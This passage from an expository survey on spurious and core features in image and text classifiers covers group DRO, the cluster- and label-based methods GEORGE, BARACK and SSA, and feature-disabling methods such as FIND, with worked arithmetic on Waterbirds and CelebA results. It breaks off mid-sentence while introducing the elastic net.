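# Separating spurious from core features in a neural network's feature space with external feedback

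## What spurious and core features are, and where they sit in a network

A core feature is a learned feature that responds to what defines a class, such as the shape of a bird. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but responds to something that does not define the class, such as the water behind the bird. Neural networks readily learn both. A classifier that relies on the water can do well on ordinary test photographs but fail on a gull in a forest. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites a medical case in which networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the X-ray images.

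Class labels do not mark which features are spurious, so researchers use external feedback, meaning outside information such as background labels, specially balanced data, human judgements or corrections in words. Some methods use this feedback to retrain the whole network. Others keep the learned features and change only how the network weighs them, which a classifier's structure makes possible.

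### The feature extractor and the last layer

A typical classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, a long stack of layers, turns an input x into a list of numbers h(x), the feature vector. These numbers are the activations of the penultimate layer, and each of them, h_j(x), is one neural feature. In ResNet-50, the image network behind most of the early results, the vector has 2,048 entries. The last layer is a linear map W with one row of weights for each class. For class i it computes a score, the logit:

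logit_i(x) = W_i1·h_1(x) + W_i2·h_2(x) + … + W_id·h_d(x)

The last layer computes the logit of class i by summing W_ij·h_j(x) over all neural features j, usually with a constant added, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The product W_ij·h_j(x) is therefore exactly what feature j contributes to the logit of class i, and setting W_ij to zero removes that contribution without changing h.

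A neural feature may not match any concept that has a name. One feature may respond to water, another to birds' bills, and a third to both. Features are entangled when the same neurons or directions carry both core and spurious information, and then no choice of weights cleanly separates the two.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), sets both parts at once. It looks for the parameters θ, meaning all the weights in h and W, that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

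minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y)

Here ℓ grows as the prediction for x gets further from the label y. Every example counts equally, so rare kinds of examples have little effect on the result.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the standard test case in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of an existing set of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to distinguish waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (all other species). In the training set, 95% of each class appears on its matching background and 5% on the other.

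A group is the set of examples that share a class and a value of the spurious attribute, here the background. Waterbirds therefore has four:

| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Sagawa and colleagues give the total of 4,795 images and the size of the smallest group, 56 waterbirds on land. Kirichenko and colleagues give all four group sizes, but in an order that would make the 3,498 images waterbirds on water. Only the arrangement in the table matches the 95/5 split, because 184 is 5% of the 3,682 landbirds and 56 is 5% of the 1,113 waterbirds.

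A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly but get every image in the two minority groups wrong. Average accuracy hides this failure, so the usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM, its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. (They weight the average by the groups' shares of the training set because their test set splits each class evenly between land and water.) The same network classified the training images correctly in every group, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so it had fitted those images without learning a rule that carried over to new ones.

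If the groups are known, training can aim at the worst of them directly. This is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ_{(x, y) in g} ℓ(θ; x, y)

The objective is to minimise the largest of the groups' mean losses. The 56 waterbirds on land then matter as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land whenever their mean loss is higher. This also guards against any change in the groups' proportions, because the loss on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of their losses and cannot exceed the largest one. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each training step by the weight of the example's group.

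The objective is not enough by itself, because a large network can push the loss close to zero on every training example. The average and maximum losses are then both near zero, which leaves group DRO little to improve. With standard settings, it reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious attribute, it reached 41.1%, the same as ERM. Sagawa and colleagues then penalised large weights much more strongly, so that the network could no longer fit every training example. Group DRO rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds, while ERM under the same penalty dropped to 21.3%, since it now maintained its average performance at the expense of the rare groups. Adding a correction that favours small groups raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 90.5% but lowered its average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

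### The same features under different weights

Group DRO retrains the whole network, which may be more than the problem requires. To see why, suppose the feature vector has only two entries. The first is a core feature, equal to +1 for the shape of a waterbird and −1 for the shape of a landbird. The second is a spurious feature, equal to +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. With two classes, a single score is enough, and a positive score means "waterbird".

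A waterbird on water has features (1, 1), and a waterbird on land has features (1, −1). With weights (1, 2), the first scores 1 + 2 = 3, which is correct, and the second scores 1 − 2 = −1, which is an error. Changing the weights to (2, 0.5) without changing the extractor gives scores of 2.5 and 1.5, both correct. Landbirds get the same scores with the signs reversed.

The example also shows how the two training objectives, ERM and group DRO, can favour different weights. The usual logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score, counted as positive when it favours the right class. With weights (1, 2), the loss is 0.049 on a majority example and 1.313 on a minority one. With weights (2, 0.5), the losses are 0.079 and 0.201. If 99% of the training examples are majority examples, the average losses are 0.061 and 0.080, so ERM favours (1, 2), which gets every minority example wrong. Group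 DRO favours (2, 0.5), because its worst-group loss is 0.201 rather than 1.313. At the 95% of Waterbirds, the averages are 0.112 and 0.085, so ERM would favour (2, 0.5) too. However, the core feature in this example is always right. A real one is noisy, and the noisier it is, the more the background can improve the prediction.

Real networks separate core and spurious features less cleanly, though on Waterbirds they come close. Kirichenko and colleagues fed a trained network the bird alone, the background alone, and the two combined. The logits for the bird plus those for the background were close to the logits for the whole image. They call this logit additivity and conclude that the network computes the two kinds of feature nearly independently and sums them in the last layer. The evidence comes from one dataset, built by pasting birds onto scenes, and additive logits don't prove that separate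 neurons carry the two kinds of feature. The result still lent support to Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), their method of fitting a new last layer on balanced data.

### Why class labels do not settle the matter

Someone still has to say which weights are the good ones. An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, run for another purpose, shows why. They kept the Waterbirds images but had the network classify the background instead of the bird, which made the bird the spurious feature and the background the core one. In one version they also removed the 240 minority images, leaving every waterbird on water and every landbird on land. Labelling the birds and labelling the backgrounds then give the same labels for the same images, so no learning procedure that has only those images and labels can determine which task it is meant to solve. When tested on all four groups, the networks reached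 38.4% accuracy on the worst group when the bird was the target and 36.1% when the background was.

With the 240 images left in, the labels provide some evidence about which feature is core, because in those images the label follows the bird. ERM does not have to use this evidence, since it can fit the few exceptions one by one. Using it deliberately requires knowing or guessing which images they are. Looking at the network's mistakes may not help. Singla and Feizi (2021) point out in *Salient ImageNet* that a network can use a spurious feature to classify all the images of a class correctly, leaving no mistakes to examine.

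External feedback fills this gap, and its price varies a good deal with the kind:

- Group labels for the training set. Group DRO needs one for every example, 4,795 on Waterbirds and 162,770 on CelebA, and somebody must know beforehand which attribute to label. The labels can be rough. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender on CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, against 86.7% with the exact groups and 37.8% for ERM.
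- Balanced held-out data, in which all groups are the same size. Far fewer examples need labels, but the rarest group limits the size of the set. Blond men are the rarest group in CelebA, about one training image in 117, so a hundred of them would take a search through nearly 12,000 faces.
- Background labels, or masks that mark which pixels belong to the object. Waterbirds got its masks free from the older bird collection. For a dataset as large as ImageNet, with its thousand classes, Singla and Feizi consider marking attributes by hand too expensive to scale.
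- People's judgements of visualised features. Singla and Feizi paid crowd workers $0.10 a task to judge 1,160 pairs of a class and a neural feature. With five answers to each pair that makes about $580 before fees and bonuses. The method covers only what a picture can highlight, and they warn that it may miss attributes such as gender or race.
- Words. A person names the concept that should not count, which takes a moment, but the method then needs a second model that can connect the words to directions in feature space.

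Kirichenko and colleagues observe that virtually all methods in this field use group-labelled data to tune their settings, even those that train without group labels.

### Two meanings of "spurious"

Researchers use "spurious" in two senses, and the difference affects what feedback can achieve. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) use the first sense in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, where a feature is spurious if it correlates with the label in the training data but not in the test data. Formally, the distribution of the feature s depends on the label y in training, P(s | y), but not in testing, P(s), while everything else stays the same. They find the same view in several earlier papers and add that some such features are harmless. Whether a feature is spurious in this sense depends on the two distributions, and one can check it by counting.

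Singla and Feizi instead define core and spurious attributes by their relation to the object. Core attributes are always part of the object's definition; spurious ones tend to occur with the object but are not part of it. This distinction depends on what people take the object to be and on how the question is worded. In a first trial, Singla and Feizi told workers that an attribute was spurious if removing it would not change the label. Workers then marked "limbs" as spurious for the class "dog", because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. Singla and Feizi reworded the question to ask about the object's definition, which makes limbs core. They also offer a formal definition, in which spurious attributes carry no further information about the label once the core ones are known, but they call even that incomplete.

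On Waterbirds the object-based and distributional definitions agree, because the makers of the test set deliberately broke the link between bird and background. The definitions disagree on ImageNet-9, a selection of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes. The background is not part of the object, so it is spurious by the object-based definition. But it helps predict the class in the validation photographs just as it did in training, so with those as the test data it is not spurious by the distributional definition. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a last layer fitted to the ordinary photographs scored 92% on objects against black and 86% on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, a sign that it was using the background. When they refitted it on a mixture of ordinary and random-background images, accuracy on the random backgrounds improved significantly. Accuracy on the original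 photographs fell a little, because the network now made less use of a background that was still informative there. That small loss is an intended result under the object-based definition, but counts as damage under the distributional one.

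## Inferring hidden groups from the feature space, from 2020

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but for many datasets nobody has recorded the groups, or sometimes even noticed them. In *No Subclass Left Behind* (2022, first published in 2020), Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues look for the missing groups in the feature vectors of an ordinary ERM network. They address hidden stratification, where a class contains subclasses that the labels do not distinguish and a model's accuracy differs widely between them. They cite a chest X-ray model that recognised collapsed lungs much less reliably in images without a chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so the images without one are the clinically important ones.

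On Waterbirds, the subclasses are the four groups. A subclass can also be a rare kind of object with no spurious attribute involved, such as one digit in a class of several digits. The method treats both cases the same way.

### Why a subclass with more errors is partly separable

Hidden stratification has two main causes. A subclass may resemble another class so closely that no model could classify it well, which Sohoni and colleagues call inherent hardness. A subclass may also be rare, so a model trained with ERM can misclassify it with little effect on average performance. Subclass labels can help with rarity but not with inherent hardness.

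Their Example 3.1 isolates the effect of rarity. Every data point has two attributes, Z₁ and Z₂, each equal to +1 or −1. The class label is Z₂ and nobody records Z₁, so each class contains two hidden subclasses. Each subclass forms its own Gaussian cloud in feature space. Within each class, one subclass has a share of 1 − α and the other a share of α. For linear classifiers trained with a regularised logistic loss, Sohoni and colleagues prove that some arrangements of the clouds lead to the following worst-subclass accuracies as α shrinks towards zero:

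- ERM: O(α)
- Group DRO: 1 − O(α)

O(α) means at most some constant times α. If the constant were 1 and the rare share were 1%, ERM would have at most 1% accuracy on its worst subclass, and group DRO would have at least 99%. ERM fits its boundary to the common subclasses, which in these distributions puts the rare ones on the wrong side. The proof shows how badly ERM can do on suitably chosen distributions, and it may usually do much better.

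Group DRO can only help here if it is given the subclasses. Clustering cannot find subclasses that overlap completely in feature space, but such subclasses have no difference in error rate to repair. The last layer computes its prediction from h(x) alone, so two subclasses with the same distribution of feature vectors must have the same error rate.

Suppose a network misclassifies 40% of waterbirds on land and 2% of waterbirds on water. The misclassified birds are those whose feature vectors lie on the landbird side of the decision boundary. If we guess "land background" for these birds and "water background" for the rest, we will be right for 40% of the birds on land and 98% of those on water. With equal numbers of both, that is 69% overall, compared with 50% by chance. The guess becomes more accurate as the gap between the two error rates widens.

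This argument applies only to data on which the accuracies differ. The ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, so the argument does not guarantee any separation on those images. Partial separation also does not guarantee that a subclass forms a distinct cluster that a clustering algorithm can find, so this has to be tested empirically.

### GEORGE: clusters in place of group labels

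Sohoni and colleagues call their method GEORGE. It has four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on the class labels and record the feature vector h(x) of every example.
2. Reduce the vectors to a few dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.
3. Split each class separately into clusters.
4. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups, and keep the version with the highest worst-cluster accuracy on the validation set.

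The third step, clustering, took the most work because standard methods such as k-means often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and these are frequently the rare subclasses that matter. GEORGE therefore chooses the number of clusters by the silhouette criterion. Each point's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 when the clusters are compact and far apart. GEORGE then over-clusters, splitting the data more finely to catch small clusters, and discards the extra clusters that look like artefacts. Without that filter, the extra clusters would make the worst-cluster accuracy unstable and too pessimistic.

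GEORGE uses only class labels and receives no external feedback, so it cannot tell whether a cluster reflects a spurious attribute, a rare subclass or a stylistic difference. In 60% of the runs on handwritten digits, it split the sevens into two writing styles. Group DRO then guards against poor performance on whichever clusters GEORGE finds. GEORGE could not find a cluster of waterbirds on land if every waterbird in the training set were on water.

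Sohoni and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an idealised version. They assume that every subclass is a different Gaussian in a feature space the method can recover, and that each example counts towards the subclasses in proportion to its probability of belonging to them. The gap between the worst-subclass loss and the best achievable then shrinks as 1/√n with n training examples, up to logarithmic factors, which is the same rate as with true subclass labels. The experiments instead used features from trained networks, which need not be Gaussian, and assigned each example to a single cluster.

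### What GEORGE found and gained

The experiments covered four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, a skin lesion dataset, and U-MNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits that keeps only 5% of the eights and where the task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest. Compared with ERM, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds, from 93.9% to 95.7% on U-MNIST and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points on these three. Group DRO with the true subclass labels reached 96.8% on U-MNIST and 89.3% on CelebA, so GEORGE's clusters gave more than half of the gain from true labels on U-MNIST and about a quarter on CelebA.

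Averaged over the four datasets, GEORGE cut the worst-subclass error by 22% in relative terms, and group DRO with true labels cut it by 51%. On Waterbirds, for example, GEORGE lowered the error from 36.7% to 23.8%, a cut of 35%. The 22% average takes the worst subclass of skin lesions to be those that needed a biopsy, where GEORGE barely changed the error. If that subclass is instead all benign lesions without a coloured patch, where GEORGE did slightly worse than ERM, the average drops to about 19%.

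The paper also reports a separate gain of 22 percentage points on Waterbirds. By default, Sohoni and colleagues reweighted the validation set to match the training set, with 5% of each class on the unusual background. Without the reweighting, unusual backgrounds are as common as usual ones, and worst-cluster accuracy becomes a better guide for choosing among versions of the network. GEORGE then reached 83.3%, against 60.7% for ERM. It still used no group labels, but it benefited from a validation set whose makers had balanced the backgrounds.

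The clusters behind these gains were far from pure. On Waterbirds, the cluster that best matched waterbirds on land contained 91% of them, about 51 of the 56 in the training set, but they made up only 19% of the cluster. The rest were about 217 waterbirds on water. Still, clustering had raised their share from 5% of the class to 19% of a group that group DRO could single out. On CelebA, blond men made up 14% of their best cluster. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection, that share rose to 93% and GEORGE's worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 87.3%. On the other datasets, the BiT version did worse than the ordinary one.

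On the skin lesions, the clusters were more useful for finding the model's weaknesses than for fixing them. The task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, and 48% of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. Sohoni and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. The ERM model scored 0.957 overall, 0.922 counting only benign images without a patch, and 0.875 counting only benign lesions that had needed a biopsy.

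No method improved these figures much, and even group DRO with true labels reached only 0.923 and 0.875. But in 70% of the runs, the clustering separated the biopsied lesions from the other patch-free ones without any biopsy information in its input. At least 77% of the images in one cluster had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in each of the others. Sohoni and colleagues warn that if a clinic set a single decision threshold from the overall curve, sensitivity on the difficult lesions would be lower than intended.

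Worst-cluster accuracy can therefore warn of poor accuracy on a hidden group, though imprecisely. For ERM on Waterbirds, it was 76.8%, between the overall accuracy of 97.3% and the true worst-group accuracy of 63.3%. It was also higher than the true worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but slightly lower on U-MNIST, at 92.3% against 93.9%.

### BARACK: a few group labels

*BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) adds external feedback in the form of group labels for a small part of the training set. It trains a network on these examples to predict the group, fills in the missing group labels with the predictions, and then trains a new classifier with group DRO on the completed set. Unlike GEORGE, which uses the features of a first classifier, BARACK predicts the groups from the images with a separate network.

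BARACK also gives the group predictor the class label, which every training example has. It does this by adding the logarithms of the group frequencies within that class to the network's outputs. A waterbird cannot belong to either landbird group, so those groups get probability zero, and the network only has to tell a land background from a water background. Leaving out the class label lowered the final worst-group accuracy on every dataset, often by 10 points or more.

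The main experiments used 32 labelled examples from each group for training and 32 more for validation. The task in U-CIFAR10, the fourth dataset in the table, is to tell animals from vehicles, with only 5% of the aeroplanes kept in the data.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | GEORGE | JTT | EIIL | BARACK | Group DRO, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.6 | 76.2 | 88.0 | 87.3 | 89.6 | 90.9 |
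| CelebA | 39.7 | 53.7 | 77.8 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 89.3 |
| U-MNIST | 93.4 | 95.7 | 96.2 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 98.6 |
| U-CIFAR10 | 88.4 | 93.4 | 89.0 | 85.3 | 94.5 | 97.0 |

JTT gives extra weight to examples that an earlier model misclassified, and EIIL infers a split of the data from an earlier model's behaviour. Both use group labels only on the validation set. Among methods without full group labels, BARACK scored highest on three datasets and was 0.3 points behind EIIL on U-MNIST, a gap well within the variation between runs.

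Part of this success comes from how the networks were pretrained. The image networks, except those for U-MNIST, started from weights pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs. When Sohoni and colleagues used a network pretrained without labels, BARACK's score on Waterbirds fell to 73.3%, or 83.0% with data augmentation. Group DRO with all the labels also fell, to 79.6%, or 85.1% with augmentation.

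The paper describes the labelled share as 1–33% of the training points, but this seems to be a percentage of the smallest group. On CelebA, BARACK beat the baselines with 16 labels per group, which is 1.2% of the 1,387 blond men. The 64 labels across all four groups are 0.04% of the training set. Finding those examples by labelling images at random would take far more labels, though. In Waterbirds, one image in 86 shows a waterbird on land, so finding 32 of them would take about 2,740 of the 4,795 images. Labelling a random 10%, about 480 images, would yield about six.

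### What the bounds guarantee

BARACK's bounds relate the excess worst-group loss to the number of labels. Let n be the number of training examples, m the number with group labels, q the share of the rarest group, and r the group predictor's highest error rate on any group. The last column of the table gives the values when a random 10% of Waterbirds has group labels, so n = 4,795, m = 480 and q = 56/4,795. The bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors, so the values show only how the terms scale.

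| Method | Bound on the excess worst-group loss | Waterbirds, 10% labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO on the labelled examples alone | 1/√(qm) | 0.42 |
| BARACK with a group predictor of error r | r/q + 1/√(qn) | 86r + 0.13 |
| Basic BARACK | 1/(q√m) | 3.9 |
| BARACK with a semi-supervised group predictor | 1/(q√n) + 1/(qm) | 1.4 |

In the bound for the labelled examples alone, qm is the expected number of labelled examples in the rarest group, here 5.6. The error of an average over k examples typically shrinks as 1/√k. BARACK uses all 56 examples of the group instead of 5.6, which lowers this term to 0.13, but it adds a term for mistakes in the predicted labels. The added term is r/q because even a small error rate in a large group can produce enough mislabelled examples to outnumber the members of a small group.

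Basic BARACK therefore has a weaker guarantee than discarding the unlabelled data. Its bound is larger by a factor of 1/√q, about 9 on Waterbirds, even though it assumes that a perfect group predictor exists. The bound in terms of r drops below 0.42 only if the group predictor's error rate is under about 0.3%, assuming the omitted constants equal one. The semi-supervised version, which also trains the group predictor on unlabelled images, has a better rate when m is at least of order √n and further technical conditions hold.

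In the experiments, BARACK always beat group DRO trained on the labelled subset alone, so the general bounds do not explain its success. On Waterbirds, with 32 labels per group, its group predictor correctly classified 91.5% of the worst group. At an error rate of 8.5%, the predicted group "waterbirds on land" would contain about 54 correct members and up to 87 waterbirds on water, so most of its labels could be wrong. The final classifier still came within 1.3 points of group DRO with every group label correct.

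Sohoni and colleagues suggest that the predictor's mistakes were nearly random. If the mistakes within a true group are unrelated to how hard an example is to classify, the wrongly added birds dilute the predicted group, but its loss stays high and group DRO still gives it more weight. Under this assumption, they prove that BARACK's bound is at least as good as the corresponding bound for ERM, apart from a small statistical error. For some distributions, ERM's worst-group loss is at least ln(1/q)/ln C times the best achievable, up to a small error, where C is the number of classes. This factor is 6.4 at the group sizes of Waterbirds.

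To test the assumption, the paper flipped some of the true group labels at random, matching the rate of each kind of mistake BARACK's predictor had made. Group DRO trained on these labels usually scored about the same as BARACK. BARACK did worse only on U-MNIST with few labels, which suggests its predictor's mistakes there were more harmful than random ones.

With eight labels per group on U-CIFAR10, semi-supervised training raised the group predictor's worst-group accuracy from 42.9% to 83.7%. This further improved the final classifier's worst-group accuracy, from 90.4% to 94.0%.

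### Spread Spurious Attribute

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, developed much the same idea at the same time, with the semi-supervised step built in. Their method, SSA, takes its group labels from the validation set. It trains a network to predict the spurious attribute, using the labelled examples and any unlabelled examples on which the network's predictions are confident. It then labels the whole training set and runs group DRO.

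A network becomes confident about common groups sooner than about rare ones. With one confidence threshold for all groups on CelebA, only 0.68% of the unlabelled examples that passed were blond men, below their true share of 0.83%. SSA sets a separate threshold for each group so that every group contributes a similar number of examples, including the labelled ones. This cut the selection from 105,154 examples to 2,426, of which 29.5% were blond men. With 5% of the validation set labelled, the attribute predictor's accuracy on blond men rose from 67.8% to 75.7%.

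With all the validation labels, SSA reached 89.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA. Group DRO, which also used labels for the training set, reached 89.2% and 88.5%. SSA also matched group DRO on two text datasets. When Nam and colleagues used only 10% of the Waterbirds validation set, they trained the attribute predictor on 58 labelled images, six of them from the worst group, and the final classifier still reached 88.9%.

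Finding those six images required labelling fewer images than finding the six in a random tenth of the training set. The validation set contains equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water, so 58 of its images were enough. A random sample of 58 training images would contain, on average, less than one waterbird on land. SSA therefore needs few labels partly because someone had already balanced the validation set.

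SSA scored higher than BARACK on CelebA, but the two used different numbers of labels, so the comparison does not show which method uses labels more efficiently. At 10% of the validation set, SSA reached 90.0% with nearly 2,000 labels, only 18 of them for blond men. BARACK reached 83.8% with 256 labels, 64 of them for blond men.

GEORGE, BARACK and SSA differ in where they get their groups, but all three then train an entire new network with group DRO. None tests whether the original network's features would have been good enough under different weights.

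### Two successors from 2026

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) returns to the setting without group labels. It sorts examples by whether a briefly trained network classifies them correctly, rather than by clustering their features. Each class splits into an "easy" branch for correctly classified examples and a "hard" branch for errors, and either branch can split again. The network gets a separate output for each branch and continues training. The finished classifier keeps the branches, so it predicts both a class and a branch for each new image.

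The method relies on the network learning the spurious feature first. Let ρ be the share of examples on which the spurious attribute agrees with the label, and ε the rate at which the early network departs from the spurious attribute. The share of minority examples among its errors is then:

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this gives 0.049/0.068, or 72%, although the minority groups make up 5% of the data. In the experiments, the hard branches captured 82% of landbirds on water and 74% of waterbirds on land.

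Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, against 76.2% and 53.7% for GEORGE. The gain on CelebA came with lower average accuracy, 88.4% against GEORGE's 94.6%. GEORGE did better on both digit datasets, with 95.7% against 93.7% on U-MNIST and 76.4% against 72.9% on a version with coloured digits. Garg and colleagues copied GEORGE's scores from earlier papers rather than rerunning it. They attribute the weaker sorting on U-MNIST to the network classifying many of the rare eights correctly at the start, which left fewer of them among the errors. Sorting by mistakes therefore works best where a spurious feature is easy to learn, while clustering can also find a rare subclass that the network classifies fairly well.

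Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, infer groups during training and then use group labels to refit the last layer. After a short period of ERM, ProME computes the average feature vector of each class, called its prototype. It scores every example by its similarity to the prototype of its own class minus its similarity to the prototype of the other class:

margin = cos(h(x), own prototype) − cos(h(x), other prototype)

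Here h(x) is a projected and normalised version of the feature vector. A waterbird on land should have a low margin if the network relies on the background. ProME divides the training set at the median margin and continues training the same network, with penalties that discourage the two halves from having different losses or favouring different classifiers. It saves several versions of the network during training. For each version, it freezes the feature extractor and fits a new last layer to group-balanced validation data. It then keeps the combination of feature extractor and last layer with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

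ProME reached 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic online comments. Its average of 87.0% was 3.1 points above the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. Most of that lead comes from CivilComments. Deep Feature Reweighting had already reached 92.9% on Waterbirds, and SSA scored higher than ProME on CelebA, with 89.8%. Wang and colleagues took the competing scores from the original papers, which used different protocols.

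They also report that examples whose background conflicts with the label made up 68% of the low-margin half on Waterbirds. This figure probably comes from the test images, where such conflicts are far more common. It cannot describe the training set, which has only 240 such images, enough to fill at most 10% of a half with about 2,400.

A controlled comparison on Waterbirds casts more doubt on the role of the margins. Wang and colleagues trained four variants, including one that split the examples by loss instead of margin and one without the penalties. Before the refit, their worst-group accuracies ranged from 69.0% to 81.2%. After it, they ranged from 90.3% for the margin-based split to 91.6% for the loss-based split. With three runs per variant, the differences after the refit are within the noise. Fitting a new last layer on group-labelled data removed nearly all the advantage of one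 way of inferring groups over another.

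## People inspect and switch off single features, from 2020

Group labels and clusters sort the training examples and leave it to training to decide which features to use. A person can also comment on the model's reasons directly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, collected such comments on the input itself. For each training example n, a person marks the parts of the input that should not matter, such as the water around a bird. The mask A_nd is 1 if input value d is irrelevant for example n, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises this loss:

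Σ_n Σ_k −y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

Here ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k, and y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The λ₁ term, between the usual classification loss and a penalty on large weights, is new. It grows when a small change to a marked pixel would change the predictions. Ross and colleagues tested it on Decoy MNIST, which adds a grey square to one corner of each MNIST image. The square's shade indicates the digit in the training data but is random in the test data. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in testing. When the squares were marked, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the network's level on digits without squares.

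This method corrects the explanation of one input at a time. Ross and colleagues wanted a separate mask for each example because the same part of the input can matter in one example and not in another. The effect of pixel d on the logit of class i is Σ_j W_ij · ∂h_j/∂x_d, a sum over all neural features, so the penalty does not choose among them. Training can shrink this sum by lowering the weight of a neuron that responds to water, by changing the neuron, or by letting the contributions of several neurons cancel out. The method therefore doesn't show people which neuron responds to water. Masks also take work to make. On a toy dataset, the network needed about 1,000 of them to switch to a different rule, or 50 if every training step included masked examples.

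### FIND: word clouds and a mask on the last layer

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, asked people about the learned features instead. Their method is for text classifiers, and they tested it mainly on small convolutional networks with 30 neural features. Each feature scans a text for phrases of two, three or four words and takes the value of its strongest match. The method has five steps:

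1. Trace each feature's value on every training text back to the words that produced it. The tracing technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides a neuron's activation among its inputs in proportion to their contributions.
2. Draw a word cloud for each feature, with larger type for the phrases that activate it more.
3. Ask people which class the word cloud is relevant to, with "it could be either" as an option.
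4. Compare the majority answer with the class that the feature supports according to the weights W, and disable the feature if they differ.
5. Freeze the feature extractor and tune the last layer again on the original training data.

A matrix Q of the same shape as W does the disabling. The predicted probabilities become:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)·h(x) + b)

The symbol ⊙ means that each entry of W is multiplied by the matching entry of Q, and b is a constant for each class. All entries of Q start at 1. To disable feature j, FIND sets column j of Q to zero, which removes the feature's contribution to every class. Q stays fixed during the final tuning, so the feature stays disabled. The weights of other features that respond to the same spurious cue can still grow, because the tuning data contain the same correlation.

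Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, answered each question. Each task had three networks with 30 word clouds per network, for a total of 900 answers per task. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues do not report how many different people took part.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues first checked whether people can judge features from word clouds. They trained classifiers on only 500 restaurant reviews, so that some features would be poor, and ranked the features by the workers' answers. They measured performance by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes. Disabling the ten best-rated features lowered it from 0.732 to 0.676, and disabling the middle ten lowered it to 0.710. Disabling the ten worst raised it to 0.743, though this gain is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.04 across the three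 networks. So the workers could tell useful features from useless ones. They could not do this for recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. In those networks, disabling the middle ten features hurt performance more than disabling the top ten. The researchers suspect that the word clouds for recurrent networks misrepresented what the features do.

The clearest gain came with classifiers trained on newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. Many features for the atheism class responded to the names of people who posted often, such as Keith and Schneider. The workers' answers led to the removal of 14 of the 30 features on average. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on other posts from the same newsgroups, where the names still helped, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two subjects. Sentiment classifiers trained on clothing reviews gained much less, as most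 of their features were already relevant. The workers rejected six features, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in positive reviews but aren't why the reviews are positive. Macro F1 on music reviews rose from 0.695 to 0.701.

Neither test included networks with the same number of features disabled at random, so some of the gains might have come simply from having fewer features. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) includes this kind of control for images. Its system, MILAN, writes a short description of what each neuron responds to, so searching the descriptions for "text", "word" or "letter" can replace the crowd. In a ResNet-18 trained on images containing spurious text, nearly a third of the neurons detected text. Removing text neurons raised accuracy on an adversarial test set by 4.9 percentage points, while removing arbitrary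 neurons helped much less. The network still relied on the text to some extent.

### Sparse last layers

Thirty features are few enough to inspect one by one. The language model BERT has 768, which would take 7,680 answers at ten per feature, and ResNet-50 has 2,048. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, shortened the list by refitting the last layer so that each class depends on only a few features. They kept the extractor fixed and used a standard statistical method, the elastic net. For a single numerical output y, it solves:

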